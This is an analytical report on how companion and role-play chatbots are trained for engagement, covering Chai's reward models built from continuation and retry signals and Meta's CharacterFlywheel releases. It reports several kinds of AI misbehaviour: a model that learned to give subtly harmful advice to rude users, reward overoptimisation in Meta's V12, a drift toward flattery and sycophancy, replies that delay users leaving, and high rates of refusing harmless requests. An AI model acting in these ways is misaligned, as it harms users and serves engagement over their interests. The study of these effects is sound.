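The fourth most used character in Lee and Joseph's data is Alice the Bully, with 259 million interactions. In her greeting, she insults the user and bumps into them on purpose. Suppose the user tells her to watch where she is going, and the model produces two replies. In the first, Alice apologises and asks how she can help. In the second, she laughs and knocks the books out of the user's hands.

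Most people who chose this character would probably favour the second reply, because the first abandons the story they came for. But the same people would be appalled if an assistant mocked them when they asked it to proofread a job application. Which reply they prefer depends on the character and the plot, so favouring Alice's cruelty in this scene is very weak evidence of how they want an assistant to treat them.

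Choosing a harsh character like Alice doesn't show what a user wants from her in the long run. One user may want to stand up to her and another to befriend her, and the second might be delighted if she apologized after thirty turns. In *TombWriter* (2026), a study of people writing stories with AI, one participant welcomed an unexpectedly funny insult from a prickly character but was frustrated when such a character suddenly broke down and cried. Participants in *Beyond Her* (2026), a study of role-play companions, described picking a character that matched their mood, so a preference for a harsh one may not last until the next day.

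A reward model can represent all this if it scores each reply together with the character and the conversation so far. This can fail if that context is missing, for example because a developer cut long chats down to their last few messages. Suppose 80% of people prefer the taunt in Alice's story, but only 5% prefer being mocked when they ask for help with a job application. If nine-tenths of the comparisons come from stories like Alice's, the taunt wins 72.5% of all comparisons. A reward model that can't distinguish the two situations would score mockery about 1 point above politeness everywhere, including in the job application.

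People sometimes infer from very little context that a conversation is fictional. In one *JudgeProfile* (2026) case, the user only greets Obi-Wan Kenobi, the *Star Wars* character. One reply plays along, and the other explains that it comes from an AI. Six of seven people preferred the in-character reply and the seventh picked neither, while 12 of 21 language models acting as judges preferred the disclaimer. This is only one prompt, but the same difficulty appears on a larger scale.

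Ding, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *RoleRMBench & RoleRM*, tested reward models on pairs of role-play replies that shared the same character description and conversation. Random guessing would score 50%. The 17 publicly available reward models scored between 47% and 71%, and the researchers' own model, which they trained on people's rankings of role-play replies, scored 88%. Part of its lead may come from learning the standards the researchers gave their annotators, which largely matched those of the test. The annotators were also trained specialists, whose taste may differ from that of Alice's users. Even so, the general models' poor results show that a reward model needs not only the context but also training examples that show how the context changes people's judgements.

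Preferences for assistants can also make fiction worse. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had language models play 800 characters, from saints to villains, and used other models to rate how well they stayed in character. The average score fell from 3.21 for the most virtuous characters to 2.62 for the villains. Most of the drop was between flawed but decent characters and selfish ones, and the models often replaced cunning with crude aggression. The researchers blame safety training, which discourages deceit and manipulation. Their comparison can't isolate that cause, because convincing villains may be harder to write anyway, but safety training would explain why some models that do well as assistants did especially badly as villains.

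An assistant that learns from role-play may pick up a character's bad behavior even if it keeps track of the story. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people asking for help. In 100 of the stories, a helpful character gave subtly harmful advice after being insulted. The trained model then gave subtly harmful advice in 16% of ordinary conversations in which the user turned rude, although nobody had asked it to play a character. It never did so when the user stayed polite. Without the harmful-advice stories in the training set, the rate for rude users was 0.9%.

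The experiment trained the model to write whole stories, so it doesn't show that learning from role-play preferences would have the same effect. In further tests, the assistant picked up habits more readily from helpful characters than from dismissive ones. If that holds for companion data, the assistant may be less likely to pick up Alice's insults than the habits of a character who resembles an assistant, such as a psychologist who asks what brings the user in today. That psychologist is the ninth most used character in Lee and Joseph's data, with 197 million interactions.

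## Chai: a reward model trained on whether users keep talking

In March 2023, Chai, a smaller rival of Character.AI, published the first detailed public account of training a chatbot on companion usage, in a paper by Irvine and colleagues. Its models are tiny by today's standards, but the results still matter because Chai checked its training signals against both how long people talked and whether they came back a month later. The signal that most improved one of these outcomes had the least benefit for the other.

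### Four measures of engagement

The researchers wanted to avoid annotators, who are slow and expensive and who, in their view, find it hard to judge whether a reply is engaging. (Meta, by contrast, relied on annotators for its own social chat models.) They used four measures that the app could log:

- mean conversation length, the average number of messages a user sends per session;
- retry rate, the share of replies for which the user asked for another version at least once;
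- star rating, the share of rated replies that got at least a given number of stars out of four;
- day-30 retention, which is retention on the thirtieth day after a user's first conversation.

Chai's main goal was retention. But retention tests are slow and, as the company notes on its engineering blog, may leave users stuck with a bad model, so the researchers used conversation length as a proxy.

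A few very long conversations can swing the average conversation length. Of the 531,044 conversations on the platform on October 25, 2022, half had ten messages or fewer, while 0.1% had more than 5,000. Those 500 or so conversations contained at least as many messages as the shorter half combined. The researchers therefore counted only conversations of up to 100 messages. This made the average steadier, but it left out the heaviest use, and the average can now fall when a conversation gets longer. If two chats have 20 and 90 messages, the average is 55. If the longer one grows to 120, it is excluded and the average falls to 20.

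### Three ways to label a reply

To train a reward model, Chai used the same signals to create pseudo-labels that marked replies as good or bad. The continuation label marks the last K replies of a conversation as bad and all earlier ones as good. The retry label marks a reply as bad if the user asked for another version. The star label marks a rated reply as good if it got enough stars. The researchers also combined the continuation and retry labels, marking a reply as good only if the user kept talking and had not asked for another version.

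Suppose a user spends six turns hunting for treasure with a pirate captain. She asks for a new version of his third reply. In his fifth reply, he opens a chest full of gold. She writes "We did it! Good night, captain", he wishes her good night, and she closes the app.

| Captain's reply | Continuation, K=1 | Continuation, K=2 | Retry | K=2 and retry combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sets sail | Good | Good | Good | Good |
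| 2. Sights the island | Good | Good | Good | Good |
| 3. Reads the map (retried) | Good | Good | Bad | Bad |
| 4. Starts digging | Good | Good | Good | Good |
| 5. Opens the chest | Good | Bad | Good | Bad |
| 6. Says good night | Bad | Bad | Good | Bad |

With K=1, only the farewell counts as a failure. With K=2, so does the reply that led her to say good night. That makes sense for a user who left because she was bored, but here it penalises the high point of the story. Irvine and colleagues tried values of 1, 2, 4 and 8 and found that 2 produced the longest conversations. The published paper still has the placeholder "X%" where the size of the difference should be.

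### Choosing among four replies

The chatbot was GPT-J, a freely available model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which Chai had fine-tuned on novels and other literature. Training it on ordinary conversations had made it bland. The reward models were versions of GPT-2, an older model, and the smallest had 124 million parameters.

At this stage, Chai used the reward model to select replies, which was cheaper than retraining the chatbot against it. The chatbot generated several candidate replies, usually four, and users saw only the highest-scoring one, a method known as best-of-N selection. Raising the number of candidates to eight made conversations about 7% longer, and raising it to 16 made them about 14% longer, but each doubling doubled the cost of a reply. More candidates can also mean a longer wait, and when the researchers added an artificial delay, each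 second of it shortened conversations by about 3%.

The training data came from 50 million partial conversations. Each ended with a chatbot reply and came with a record of how many messages the user sent afterwards, whether the user retried the reply, and any star rating. A six-turn chat appears six times, once for each reply, so long conversations dominate the data, and nearly all of their examples are positive. With K=2, two of the three replies in a three-turn chat are negative examples, compared with two of 500 in a 500-turn chat.

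A reward model could therefore learn to favour whatever heavy users' characters tend to say, even if that isn't what kept those users talking. If heavy users mostly like romance, romantic replies will look successful, and someone who came to hunt for treasure may get the most flirtatious of the captain's four candidate replies. The reward model also reads the recent conversation, which should help it adjust to what each user wants, but Irvine and colleagues don't report testing whether it did.

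### More data, longer conversations

In the standard A/B test, Chai randomly assigned new and existing users to the chatbot with or without a reward model. It then tracked them for twelve hours, or longer if a group had fewer than 20,000 sessions by then. The researchers only compared groups from the same test, because the mix of users changed with the time of day and the season.

Reward models trained on more data produced longer conversations, and the gain followed a simple line:

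improvement in length (%) ≈ 11.4 × log₁₀(number of training examples) − 50.3

Each tenfold increase in data adds about 11 percentage points to the gain. On the fitted line, the gain is 4% with 62,000 examples, the smallest set tested, and 34% with 24 million, the largest. The measured gain at 24 million was higher, about 50%, because the researchers had also started giving the reward model more of the conversation, which added roughly 14 points. Making the reward model ten times larger added only 5 points.

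The paper's abstract reports a gain of up to 70%, but the largest gain in any single test in the body is 54%. In that test, Chai combined its reward model with a different chatbot, one from PygmalionAI, the community that collected the PIPPA conversations. The new chatbot accounted for about 17 percentage points of the gain and the reward model for about 37.

The smooth line shows that Chai could predict with some precision how much longer it could keep people talking. It doesn't show that the label was a good one, because a flawed label can produce an equally smooth line. Chai limited users who didn't pay to 70 messages a day, and many conversations stopped at exactly that length. Unless Chai removed these conversations from the data, the continuation label marked the last replies before the limit as failures, even though the user may have wanted to continue.

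### Which label brought people back

In the paper's most informative experiment, Chai gave separate groups of new users a chatbot with either no reward model or one of three reward models for thirty days. The three models differed only in the label they learned to predict. The table shows the change relative to the group with no reward model.

| Reward model predicts that | Conversation length | Retry rate | Day-30 retention |
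|---|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% (± 4.4) |
| The user does not retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% (± 4.5) |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% (± 4.5) |

The continuation label lengthened conversations more than six times as much as the retry label did, but it improved retention only half as much. If the margins are standard errors, this difference in retention is about twice its margin of error, so it is probably real but could be due to chance. The combined label's lead over the retry label alone is smaller than its margin of error, so Chai can't be sure that rewarding continuation improved retention beyond what discouraging retries already did.

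Conversation length was thus a poor proxy for retention. Chai normally tested a reward model's effect on retention only if the model had set a new record for conversation length. A model trained on retries would have failed that screen, even though it improved retention twice as much as the model that passed.

It is unclear why the retry label worked so well. All three reward models reduced retries by about the same amount, so fewer retries can't explain the difference. Perhaps people retry replies that are incoherent or out of character, and want to return to a character who rarely gives such replies. Comparing the replies each model chose and rejected would help to settle this, but the paper doesn't do so.

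The improvements in retention kept growing over the month, which counts against the idea that users were responding to novelty. Because Chai assigned users at random, the reward models almost certainly caused more people to return. The continuation label's results also fit the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, in which impulse lengthens sessions but doesn't bring people back. Users may have wanted only some of the extra conversation.

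"30% better retention" is a relative figure, and the paper doesn't give the absolute one. If 50 of every 1,000 new users would normally be chatting on day 30, the best reward model would raise that to 65, and the other 935 would be absent either way. Some of the additional 15 may have found a hobby they love, while others may keep meaning to delete the app, and retention doesn't measure the difference.

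Asking users would have helped, and Chai could do that through its star ratings. These were one of its four measures, but the paper doesn't report whether they rose in any of the A/B tests. They had little room to rise, since 84% of rated replies already had four stars and under 2% had one star.

The researchers did train reward models on the star ratings. Models that predicted whether a reply would get at least two or three stars made conversations 9–10% longer, while one that predicted whether it would get all four made them only 1% longer, well within the margin of error. The researchers concluded that avoiding bad replies matters more than finding the best ones. It may also be that the replies people rate most highly are not the ones that keep them talking, though the four-star label may just have been too noisy to learn from. The paper gives no retention results for these models.

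### Goodbyes, questions and turning points

The continuation label undervalues replies that end a conversation, as the captain's "good night" shows. Best-of-N selection can turn a slight bias of this kind into a large change in what users see, because it picks the reply the reward model scores highest, however small the margin.

Suppose a quarter of the chatbot's candidate replies end with a question, and the reward model always scores those slightly above the rest because people tend to answer questions. The user will then see a question whenever at least one of the four candidates ends with one, which happens 68% of the time (1 − 0.75⁴). With eight candidates, it happens 90% of the time. The same arithmetic applies to cliffhangers and to any reply that makes leaving feel rude. Companion apps do produce replies that delay a user's exit, but Chai's published results don't show whether this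 training made them more common.

In practice the effect would be weaker, because a reward model trained on enough conversations can learn that the fifth question in a row puts people off. The retry label should also help, since someone tired of questions can ask for a different reply. The label also doesn't penalise endings, because few people would retry a "good night" they were happy with. But when people retry a turning point for pleasure, as some Talkie users do, the label counts their favourite scenes as failures.

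On its blog, Chai describes another signal, which is when users edit a character's reply. It says an edit typically means the user is very frustrated after several retries. That may often be true, but someone writing a story might edit a good line to make it better. At the time, users retried about 20% of replies, edited 3% and rated 1%. With 70 million replies a day, that was about 14 million retries but only about 700,000 ratings, which helps explain why Chai built its reward model on behaviour rather than opinions.

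### From retention to screen time

In May 2023, according to its company timeline, Chai used reinforcement learning "to decrease the probability a chat session ends". Chai had previously used this objective only to choose among replies, but now Chai also used it to train the model that wrote them. A month later, it deployed a larger reward model, trained on 100 million signals, to reduce retries and lengthen sessions. By the end of the year, Chai was choosing each reply from eight candidates instead of four.

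Chai's next major paper, *Blending Is All You Need* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), tested whether several small models could replace a big one. Chai took three chatbots with 6 to 13 billion parameters and randomly chose one to write each reply. Each model received the whole conversation, including the others' replies, so a user experienced a single character whose style shifted a little from turn to turn. The blend beat each of its components on engagement. It also beat OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on engagement and retention, although GPT-3.5 used about 20 times as much computation per reply.

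Lu and colleagues attribute the blend's success to the variety that comes from combining models with different strengths. This is plausible, since the blend did better than any of its parts. But the comparison with GPT-3.5 was uneven. Chai had fine-tuned the small models on conversations and used a reward model to select their replies, while it says only that it accessed GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's paid API. The result therefore shows that a system tuned for Chai's users could retain them better than a general model, but it doesn't show that model size no longer mattered. The paper also reports the group size inconsistently, as at least 10,000 users in the text and 5,000 in a chart caption.

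The paper also changed Chai's main objective from retention to time spent. In 2023, Chai had used conversation length as a stand-in for retention, but Lu and colleagues wrote that retention itself "may not perfectly align with the metrics that are of true interest". They measured time spent as the share of a group's original members who were active at a given moment. This share rises both when more people return and when those who return stay longer, so it gives heavy users more weight than retention does.

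The choice of day matters too. Vicuna, the largest of the three component models, kept fewer users at first than the other two but then lost them more slowly. A test that ended after a few days would have ruled it out, although some of the people who stayed may have liked it best.

Chai has published less detail since then. It reports that direct preference optimisation increased engagement by 20% in March 2024. This method trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies without a separate reward model. Chai also reports that a newer reinforcement learning method added 15% a year later. An announcement carried by the television station WFMJ in June 2025 says that such methods use "real human preference signals" and improve Elo scores. Elo scores are usually calculated from head-to-head comparisons, so Chai may now use explicit choices between replies as well as its older signals.

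According to the same announcement, Chai's users spend 196% more time in the app than ChatGPT's users do in theirs, or about three times as long. They open it only 30% more often, so most of the difference comes from longer sessions. The extra time is weak evidence of which product people prefer, since ChatGPT's users often want a quick answer.

By November 2025, Chai's stated goal for its next generation of models was "increasing user revenue and screentime". It reported that both rose 25% the following month, when it deployed much larger models. It also still tests retention. Simplify's *Chai*, a company profile on a jobs site, summarises a June 2026 announcement that another round of reinforcement learning had improved day-30 retention by 4%.

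### How many people use Chai, and what they pay

Chai's user numbers come from the company and don't always agree. Irvine and colleagues wrote in 2023 of "millions" of daily users, but the company's timeline lists 500,000 in October of that year and over 1 million in January 2025. According to its Simplify profile, Chai was still claiming more than 1 million daily users in October 2026, and more than 10 million users over twelve months. The profile also lists about a billion messages a day, or about 1,000 for each of 1 million users. Either Chai has several million daily users, or the message count includes candidate replies that nobody sees.

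Chai's revenue has grown faster than its claimed number of users. Chai (2026) announced in February that revenue was running at $68 million a year. PR Newswire's *Conversation with CHAI AI* (2026), a company press release from July, reports a rate of over $100 million a year and a staff of about 15. That would be more than $8 million a month, well above Character.AI's record of $5.3 million. However, Character.AI's figure comes from a sworn declaration, while Chai's comes from its own publicity.

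Payment may also be better evidence of preference at Chai than at Character.AI. Chatting on Character.AI was free, whereas at Chai, at least in 2022, a subscription lifted the limit of 70 messages a day, so people who paid were buying more conversation. Some had presumably decided that it was worth the price, but others may have paid because they reached the limit at a suspenseful moment in a story.

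### Chai's safety record

Chai also published a way to measure safety. In *The Chai Platform's AI Safety Framework*, Lu, Korshuk and colleagues (2023) compiled a list of words associated with hate, self-harm, sex and violence and tracked what share of the words in users' conversations were on the list. That share fell after major updates in June 2022, October 2022 and March 2023, and they concluded that the model was safe to deploy.

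A word count is a weak basis for that conclusion, because it penalises harmless mentions of murder in a mystery story and misses a character who gently agrees with a desperate user that nobody would miss them. The paper describes other safeguards, such as running thousands of logged conversations through each new character and rejecting those whose replies a safety classifier flagged. It doesn't report how often these safeguards caught something dangerous.

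Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, later asked Chai and three competitors how they had protected children between July and September 2025. Its report, *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, found that Chai had no robust age checks and took no action when it discovered users below its minimum age. When Chai detected self-harm in a user's message, it did not direct the user to help. It had the equivalent of 6.5 people working on safety, including engineers who spent up to 40% of their time on it. Chai did test its models for weaknesses before release, and told eSafety it was introducing a system to refuse and redirect messages about self-harm.

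These findings describe Chai's procedures, not how many people were harmed. But they matter for its training data, because without reliable age checks, Chai could not keep children's reactions out of it. In eSafety's survey of 1,950 Australian children aged 10 to 17, 1% had used Chai.

Chai stopped offering free chat in Australia in March 2026. According to Simplify, Chai announced a classifier in February that detects suicidal messages as they arrive so that the character can direct the user to a helpline. In July, Chai said that Apple was reviewing its safest version yet. The app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's stores in October 2023, as PiunikaWeb's *Chai AI no longer available on Android and iOS* (2023) reported. According to Simplify, the iPhone version disappeared again on October 22, 2026, and Chai now offers a web version where existing users can keep their chats and subscriptions.

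## Meta: fifteen versions of a model for social chat

Chai trained on users' behaviour because its researchers thought annotators were slow and bad at judging what is engaging. For the characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, Meta instead had annotators choose the more engaging of two replies, trained the model on their choices, and then ran A/B tests to see whether users chatted more. Meta calls this process CharacterFlywheel. Its March 2026 technical report covers fifteen versions of the model, developed between January 2024 and April 2025, including one that failed. The appendix lists results for all fifteen, so outsiders can check some of the team's explanations against the numbers.

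Users made the characters with AI Studio, which opened in the United States on July 29, 2024. According to Meta (2024), they could set a character's name, personality, tone, avatar and tagline, then keep it private, share it with friends or publish it. Meta's examples were mild, such as a dog that gives affirmations and a guide to camera lenses. But people also used the characters for romantic role-play, which the team gave its own category when sorting conversations. In August 2026 Meta stopped people from creating or editing characters, though existing ones still work.

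The A/B tests covered "eligible users", but it is unclear how many of these, if any, were children. Mosseri and Wang (2025), in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens*, wrote that teenagers could talk only to characters focused on subjects such as education, sports and hobbies. In January 2026, Meta announced that it would pause teenagers' access to characters altogether.

### From conversations to a new model

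Each version came out of roughly the same cycle:

1. The team sampled recent conversations, both from users and from internal testers, and filtered out identifying details and unsafe material. No single character could supply more than 3% of the sample.
2. Annotators compared replies. In static comparisons, they judged two possible replies to an existing conversation. In interactive ones, they chatted with a character themselves and picked the better of two replies at every turn.
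3. The team fitted reward models to these choices.
4. It trained the language model to write replies that the reward models scored highly.
5. It gave the new version to about 10% of users and compared them for seven days with another 10% who kept the old one.

A few characters can attract most of the use, as on Character.AI, so without a cap per character the sample could come mostly from chats with a few hundred characters, such as bullies and princes. But the cap doesn't limit how much one person contributes, so someone who chats with fifty characters a week could still count for far more than someone who tries one.

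Training had three stages. First, several models, including one with 405 billion parameters that was too expensive to deploy, wrote candidate replies to each sampled conversation. If the best candidate's score was high enough, it became an example for the 70-billion-parameter production model to imitate. The team then used a small round of direct preference optimisation to fix urgent safety and style problems. Finally, it used reinforcement learning to raise the model's scores directly.

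The reinforcement learning rewarded only the next message in a conversation, so the model did not practise steering a whole conversation. It also helped to train on recent conversations. In one A/B test, users chatted 10.6% more with a model trained on conversations with the latest version than with one trained on conversations with earlier versions.

### Engagement breadth and depth

Meta judged each version on two measures. Engagement breadth is the average share of days in the test week on which a user was active. Engagement depth is the average amount of activity over the week, such as messages sent, among users who were active at least once.

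For example, a test might have three users. Ana chats every day and sends 280 messages, Ben chats on one day and sends 10, and Cara never chats. Breadth is the average of 7/7, 1/7 and 0/7, or 38%. Depth is 290 messages divided by two active users, or 145.

Suppose that with a better model, Cara chats on one day and sends 10 messages, while Ana and Ben don't change their habits. Breadth rises to 43%, but depth falls to 100, because Cara now counts as an active user and brings the average down. If Ben instead stopped chatting because of a worse model, leaving only Ana active, breadth would fall and depth would rise to 280. Depth is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many people were active, and a few people like Ana can dominate it.

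### Results by version

The table covers the eight versions Meta released after the launch. The margins are 95% confidence intervals. The last two columns show how often a reward model scored the new version's replies higher than the old version's, first in conversations with users and then in internal ones.

| Version | Released | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, users | Win rate, internal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
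| V8 | August 2024 | −0.38% (± 1.3) | +3.5% (± 4.4) | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| V9 | September 2024 | +1.73% (± 1.0) | +1.4% (± 4.5) | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| V10 | September 2024 | +2.09% (± 1.2) | +3.8% (± 3.5) | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| V11 | October 2024 | +4.47% (± 1.0) | +18.2% (± 2.5) | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| V12 | November 2024 | +0.05% (± 0.4) | −2.9% (± 2.7) | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| V13 | January 2025 | +2.12% (± 0.6) | +19.4% (± 2.3) | 58.8% | 57.3% |
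| V14 | February 2025 | +8.8% (± 2.4) | +11.2% (± 3.9) | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| V15 | March 2025 | +0.41% (± 0.5) | +5.0% (± 1.0) | 55.7% | 50.3% |

In the abstract, the team reports gains of up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth, but the breadth figure comes from V14 and the depth figure from V13. The team names V11 and V14 as its notable successes and leaves out V13.

The abstract also counts seven of the eight versions as improvements. That is true of either measure if gains of any size count, since only V8 lost breadth and only V12 lost depth. On each measure, five of the seven gains were larger than their margins of error. V10, V11, V13 and V14 clearly improved both.

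If each version was tested against the one before it and no gain faded, the results compound to about 21% more breadth and 74% more depth. Most of the growth was therefore in how much active users wrote rather than how many days they came back. Assuming that no gain faded is generous, because a seven-day test can't distinguish a lasting change from curiosity about a new model. Chai tested retention over thirty days, and the label that lengthened conversations most was not the one that brought the most people back.

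Some of the gains had little to do with how the characters talked. V9 was the first version that let users ask for pictures, and the team credits that feature with V9's entire 1.7% gain in breadth. V10 began sending pictures without being asked, which the team calls the main reason for that version's 2.1% gain.

More replies in users' own languages may help explain why V14 had the largest gain in breadth. Earlier versions often answered in English when people wrote in another language, partly because the reward model was biased towards English replies in Hindi conversations. Between V13 and V14, the share of replies in the user's own language rose from 62% to 83% for Hindi, from 45% to 90% for Hindi written in the Latin alphabet, and from 58% to 92% for Spanish. This gave these users an obvious reason to come back. Meta doesn't report how much of V14's gain came from them, but if it was a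 large share, the result mainly shows that people want replies in a language they understand.

Meta did not measure well-being, so these results don't show whether users were better off. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that developers should optimise language models for well-being, proposes voluntary follow-ups days or weeks after a conversation, using established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale. Meta had already randomly assigned people to the old or new model, so a short survey of both groups a month later could have shown whether the version that made people write 19% more also made them happier or lonelier.

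### Why annotators' choices were the main reward

To learn from users directly, Meta considered five signals: whether the user continued the conversation, reacted with love, gave a thumbs-up, gave a thumbs-down or wrote feedback. It kept only continuation and thumbs-up, and used them only to help rank the candidate replies that the model would imitate, not as the target of reinforcement learning.

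The team rejected the two signals as training targets because it found four biases in them that a language model could easily exploit. Disagreement with the annotators wasn't the reason, since in a small study, models that predicted continuation and thumbs-ups mostly agreed with the main reward model about which versions were better.

One bias comes from when users give a thumbs-up. Suppose a user asks a character to help plan a child's birthday party, and the character asks how old the child is. Few people give a thumbs-up to a question like that. They wait for the finished plan, so a model trained on thumbs-ups learns to write a long plan immediately, without asking the child's age.

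Thumbs-ups also cluster at the end of conversations, when characters tend to thank and flatter people and wish them good night. Training on thumbs-ups would therefore encourage flattery, a problem the team compares to sycophancy in ChatGPT. Chai's continuation label, by contrast, counts those same goodbyes as failures, so a character trained on it might try to prevent them.

The other two biases come from the conversation around the reply. The share of positive signals differs widely between activities, such as romantic role-play and making pictures, so a reward model can predict the signal fairly well just by recognising the activity. A user who has been enjoying the chat for an hour may also reward a mediocre reply because of the earlier conversation.

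Annotators' comparisons avoid much of the problem because both replies follow the same conversation, so the activity and the user's earlier mood can't explain why an annotator preferred one. But annotators aren't the users in those conversations. They can tell that a reply is witty or in character, but they have to guess whether it would please someone who has been confiding in that character for a month.

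A later Meta study shows that a behavioural signal can mislead badly. In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) studied a general assistant rather than characters. They trained a classifier to predict whether a user would start another session within six hours, then used it to forecast the results of 113 comparisons in later A/B tests of engagement. Of its 72 confident predictions, 24 were right, 31 predicted the wrong direction, and 17 were for comparisons where the test found no clear effect.

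All 31 reversals, in which the classifier confidently picked the wrong direction, came from comparisons between models of different capability levels. They disappeared once the researchers combined the classifier's score with the models' levels and a few other facts about them. The combined forecast still predicts only engagement, and Li and colleagues warn that a user may come back within six hours because the assistant helped or because it failed to help.

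### How V12 failed

After V11's success, the reward model gave V12 mixed scores. It rated V12's replies above V11's in 70.7% of conversations with users, a large gain given that the figure for most other versions was between 50% and 65%. In internal conversations, it rated V12's replies higher only 43.7% of the time, which made V12 look worse than V11.

The A/B test supported the more pessimistic number. Depth fell by 2.9%, barely more than the margin of error, and breadth did not change. The team concluded that reinforcement learning had pushed the model towards kinds of replies that were too rare in the reward model's training data for it to score them reliably. The team calls this overfitting, but the problem is closer to overoptimisation.

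The reason V12 put people off is less clear. The team blames a sharp increase in emoji in V11 and V12, which it says made replies seem formulaic, and it changed its annotator guidelines and training data to reduce emoji use. According to its appendix, however, 15.9% of V11 replies and 16.7% of V12 replies contained emoji, compared with 20.2% for V10 and 27.8% for V1.

The main text also says that the emoji measure changed by 238.5% over the project. The appendix gives exactly that change for the share of replies containing lists, which rose from 3.9% to 13.2%, so the main text seems to attach the figure to the wrong measure. V12 may still have used more emoji in each message, or in a different set of conversations, but the published numbers do not show the spike.

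Even a real spike wouldn't have shown that users or annotators liked emoji. In another experiment, the team removed every emoji from replies before the reward model scored them, so emoji could earn no reward. Over 120 steps of reinforcement learning, the average number of emoji per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48. The team attributes this to the model copying the style of earlier messages and then exaggerating it. Emoji may also have increased alongside something else the reward model favoured, such as an excited tone.

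After V12, the team decided that a new version should win less than 65% of the reward model's comparisons, and ideally about 60%. The team wrote that V13, V14 and V15 all kept to this limit, but by the reward model in the table, V14 won 68.1% of comparisons on user traffic. V14 was under the limit only by a second reward model, which compares two replies side by side and put its win rate at 64.0%. V11 had also exceeded 65%. V11 and V14 were two of the three most successful versions, so a strict limit might have blocked them.

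The gap between the two win rates looks like a better warning sign. It was 27 points for V12 and 11 for V14, the next largest. The team also watches for such gaps, which seems wise, but a single failure is little evidence for setting a threshold.

Slightly lower depth is also a narrow definition of failure, because a model that brought stories to a satisfying close a little sooner could have had the same result. Nothing suggests that V12 did this, and its low win rate in internal conversations makes it less likely.

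### What changed as engagement rose

Many of the differences between early and late versions are changes the team set out to make, so they don't necessarily show what users like.

| Share of replies that | Earliest figure | Latest figure | Role in the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse a harmless request (internal) | 19.6% (V1) | 14.6% (V15) | The team wanted fewer |
| Refuse a harmless request (users) | 48.8% (V9) | 20.4% (V15) | The team wanted fewer |
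| Sound preachy | 26.9% (V3) | 18.6% (V6) | The team wanted fewer |
| Break the character's instructions | 26.6% (V2) | 5.8% (V8) | Annotators flagged and corrected these |
| Have a positive tone | 47.3% (V1) | 63.0% (V8) | The team tracked it and welcomed the rise |
| Contain a list | 3.9% (V2) | 13.2% (V15) | The team watched for overuse |

Reducing needless refusals was an explicit goal of the project's safety work. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, may also have supported it, since Fortune (2025) relayed reports that he had pushed for looser limits on the chatbots, including an exemption for romantic role-play from the ban on explicit content. The fall in refusals is therefore evidence of what Meta wanted. Users may well have welcomed it, but to find out, the team would have had to test a change in the refusal rate alone.

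The same goes for staying in character. Annotators marked replies that broke a character's instructions and rewrote some of them, so the model learned from corrected examples. The team takes the result as evidence that a model can become more engaging and better at following its character's instructions at the same time. That is a fair reading, and it fits the complaints of Character.AI users whose characters turned romantic too soon. But the result doesn't show how much following instructions contributed to engagement.

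The rise in positive tone is the most interesting change because it could be a step towards sycophancy and seems less deliberate than the other changes. According to the main text, the share of replies with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60% over the whole project, but the appendix figures stop at V8, before most of the gains in engagement. V8 had the largest jump in positive tone of any version, from 55.6% to 63.0%, but no detectable gain in breadth or depth, though its test was too imprecise to rule out a small one. Still, the published results provide little evidence that a more positive tone kept people chatting.

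Positive tone is also a crude category that can't separate warmth from flattery. A language model classified the tone from the reply, and it might count a villain's delight in the user's capture as positive but not a friend's sharing in the user's grief.

Some of the model's other abilities declined. At the time of the launch, V7 scored 50.5% on MATH, a set of competition problems, while the Llama model that Meta used as its baseline scored 68.0%. On MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, V7 scored 66.6% and the baseline scored 86.0%. General knowledge declined less, from 83.6% to 79.5% on MMLU, a standard test.

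The gap was there from the earliest versions, and much of it closed as engagement rose, so these losses do not show that engagement and competence conflict. Between V2 and V14, the score on MATH rose from 35.4% to 58.7% and the score on MMLU from 72.3% to 84.5%, above the baseline. Only the MBPP score ended lower than it began, at 55.8%. The team mixed in general training data from Llama to protect such skills, which probably explains part of the recovery.

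### How much annotators agreed

All of this depends on annotators being able to recognise an engaging reply, and they often disagreed. The team had three annotators judge each pair of replies in a set taken from user conversations, then trained reward models on the results. The standard reward model matched a randomly chosen annotator's verdict about 60% of the time. When tested only on pairs where all three annotators agreed, it matched their verdict about 71% of the time.

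Random guessing would score 50%, so the model had learned a modest amount. Before training on these pairs, it scored 59% on single verdicts and 67% on unanimous ones. Single verdicts alone would have shown almost no progress from the training, because disagreement between annotators obscured it.

If the model did no better than chance on pairs with split votes, we can estimate from its two scores that the annotators disagreed on about half of all pairs. Three people choosing at random would disagree on three quarters, so the annotators shared some sense of what is engaging.

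The team found that it could train a useful reward model without agreement among annotators. Models trained on single verdicts did about as well on the unanimous pairs as models trained only on unanimous ones. This makes sense if disagreements are careless mistakes, because mistakes in both directions cancel out over many examples. But if they are differences in taste, training averages those away too. Suppose a user tells a pirate captain character that she failed an exam. One annotator prefers a reply that teases her, and two prefer one that comforts her. The reward model will learn to prefer comfort, and a user who wanted to be teased will be comforted instead.

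Unanimous pairs are also biased towards clear defects. Three people readily agree that a reply is worse if it repeats itself, forgets the plot or answers a Hindi speaker in English. They are less likely to agree about humour or how quickly a romance should develop. A model that does well on unanimous pairs may therefore be good at spotting defects but bad at predicting people's tastes.

Research on fiction and other writing suggests the same thing. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested reward models on 1,800 pairs of texts matched for grammar, accuracy and length. Standard reward models, which score about 95% on tests where one answer is objectively better, chose the preferred text 52.7% of the time. Models that wrote out their reasoning before judging did so 81.8% of the time. The preferences therefore weren't random, but the usual method of learning them missed most of the pattern.

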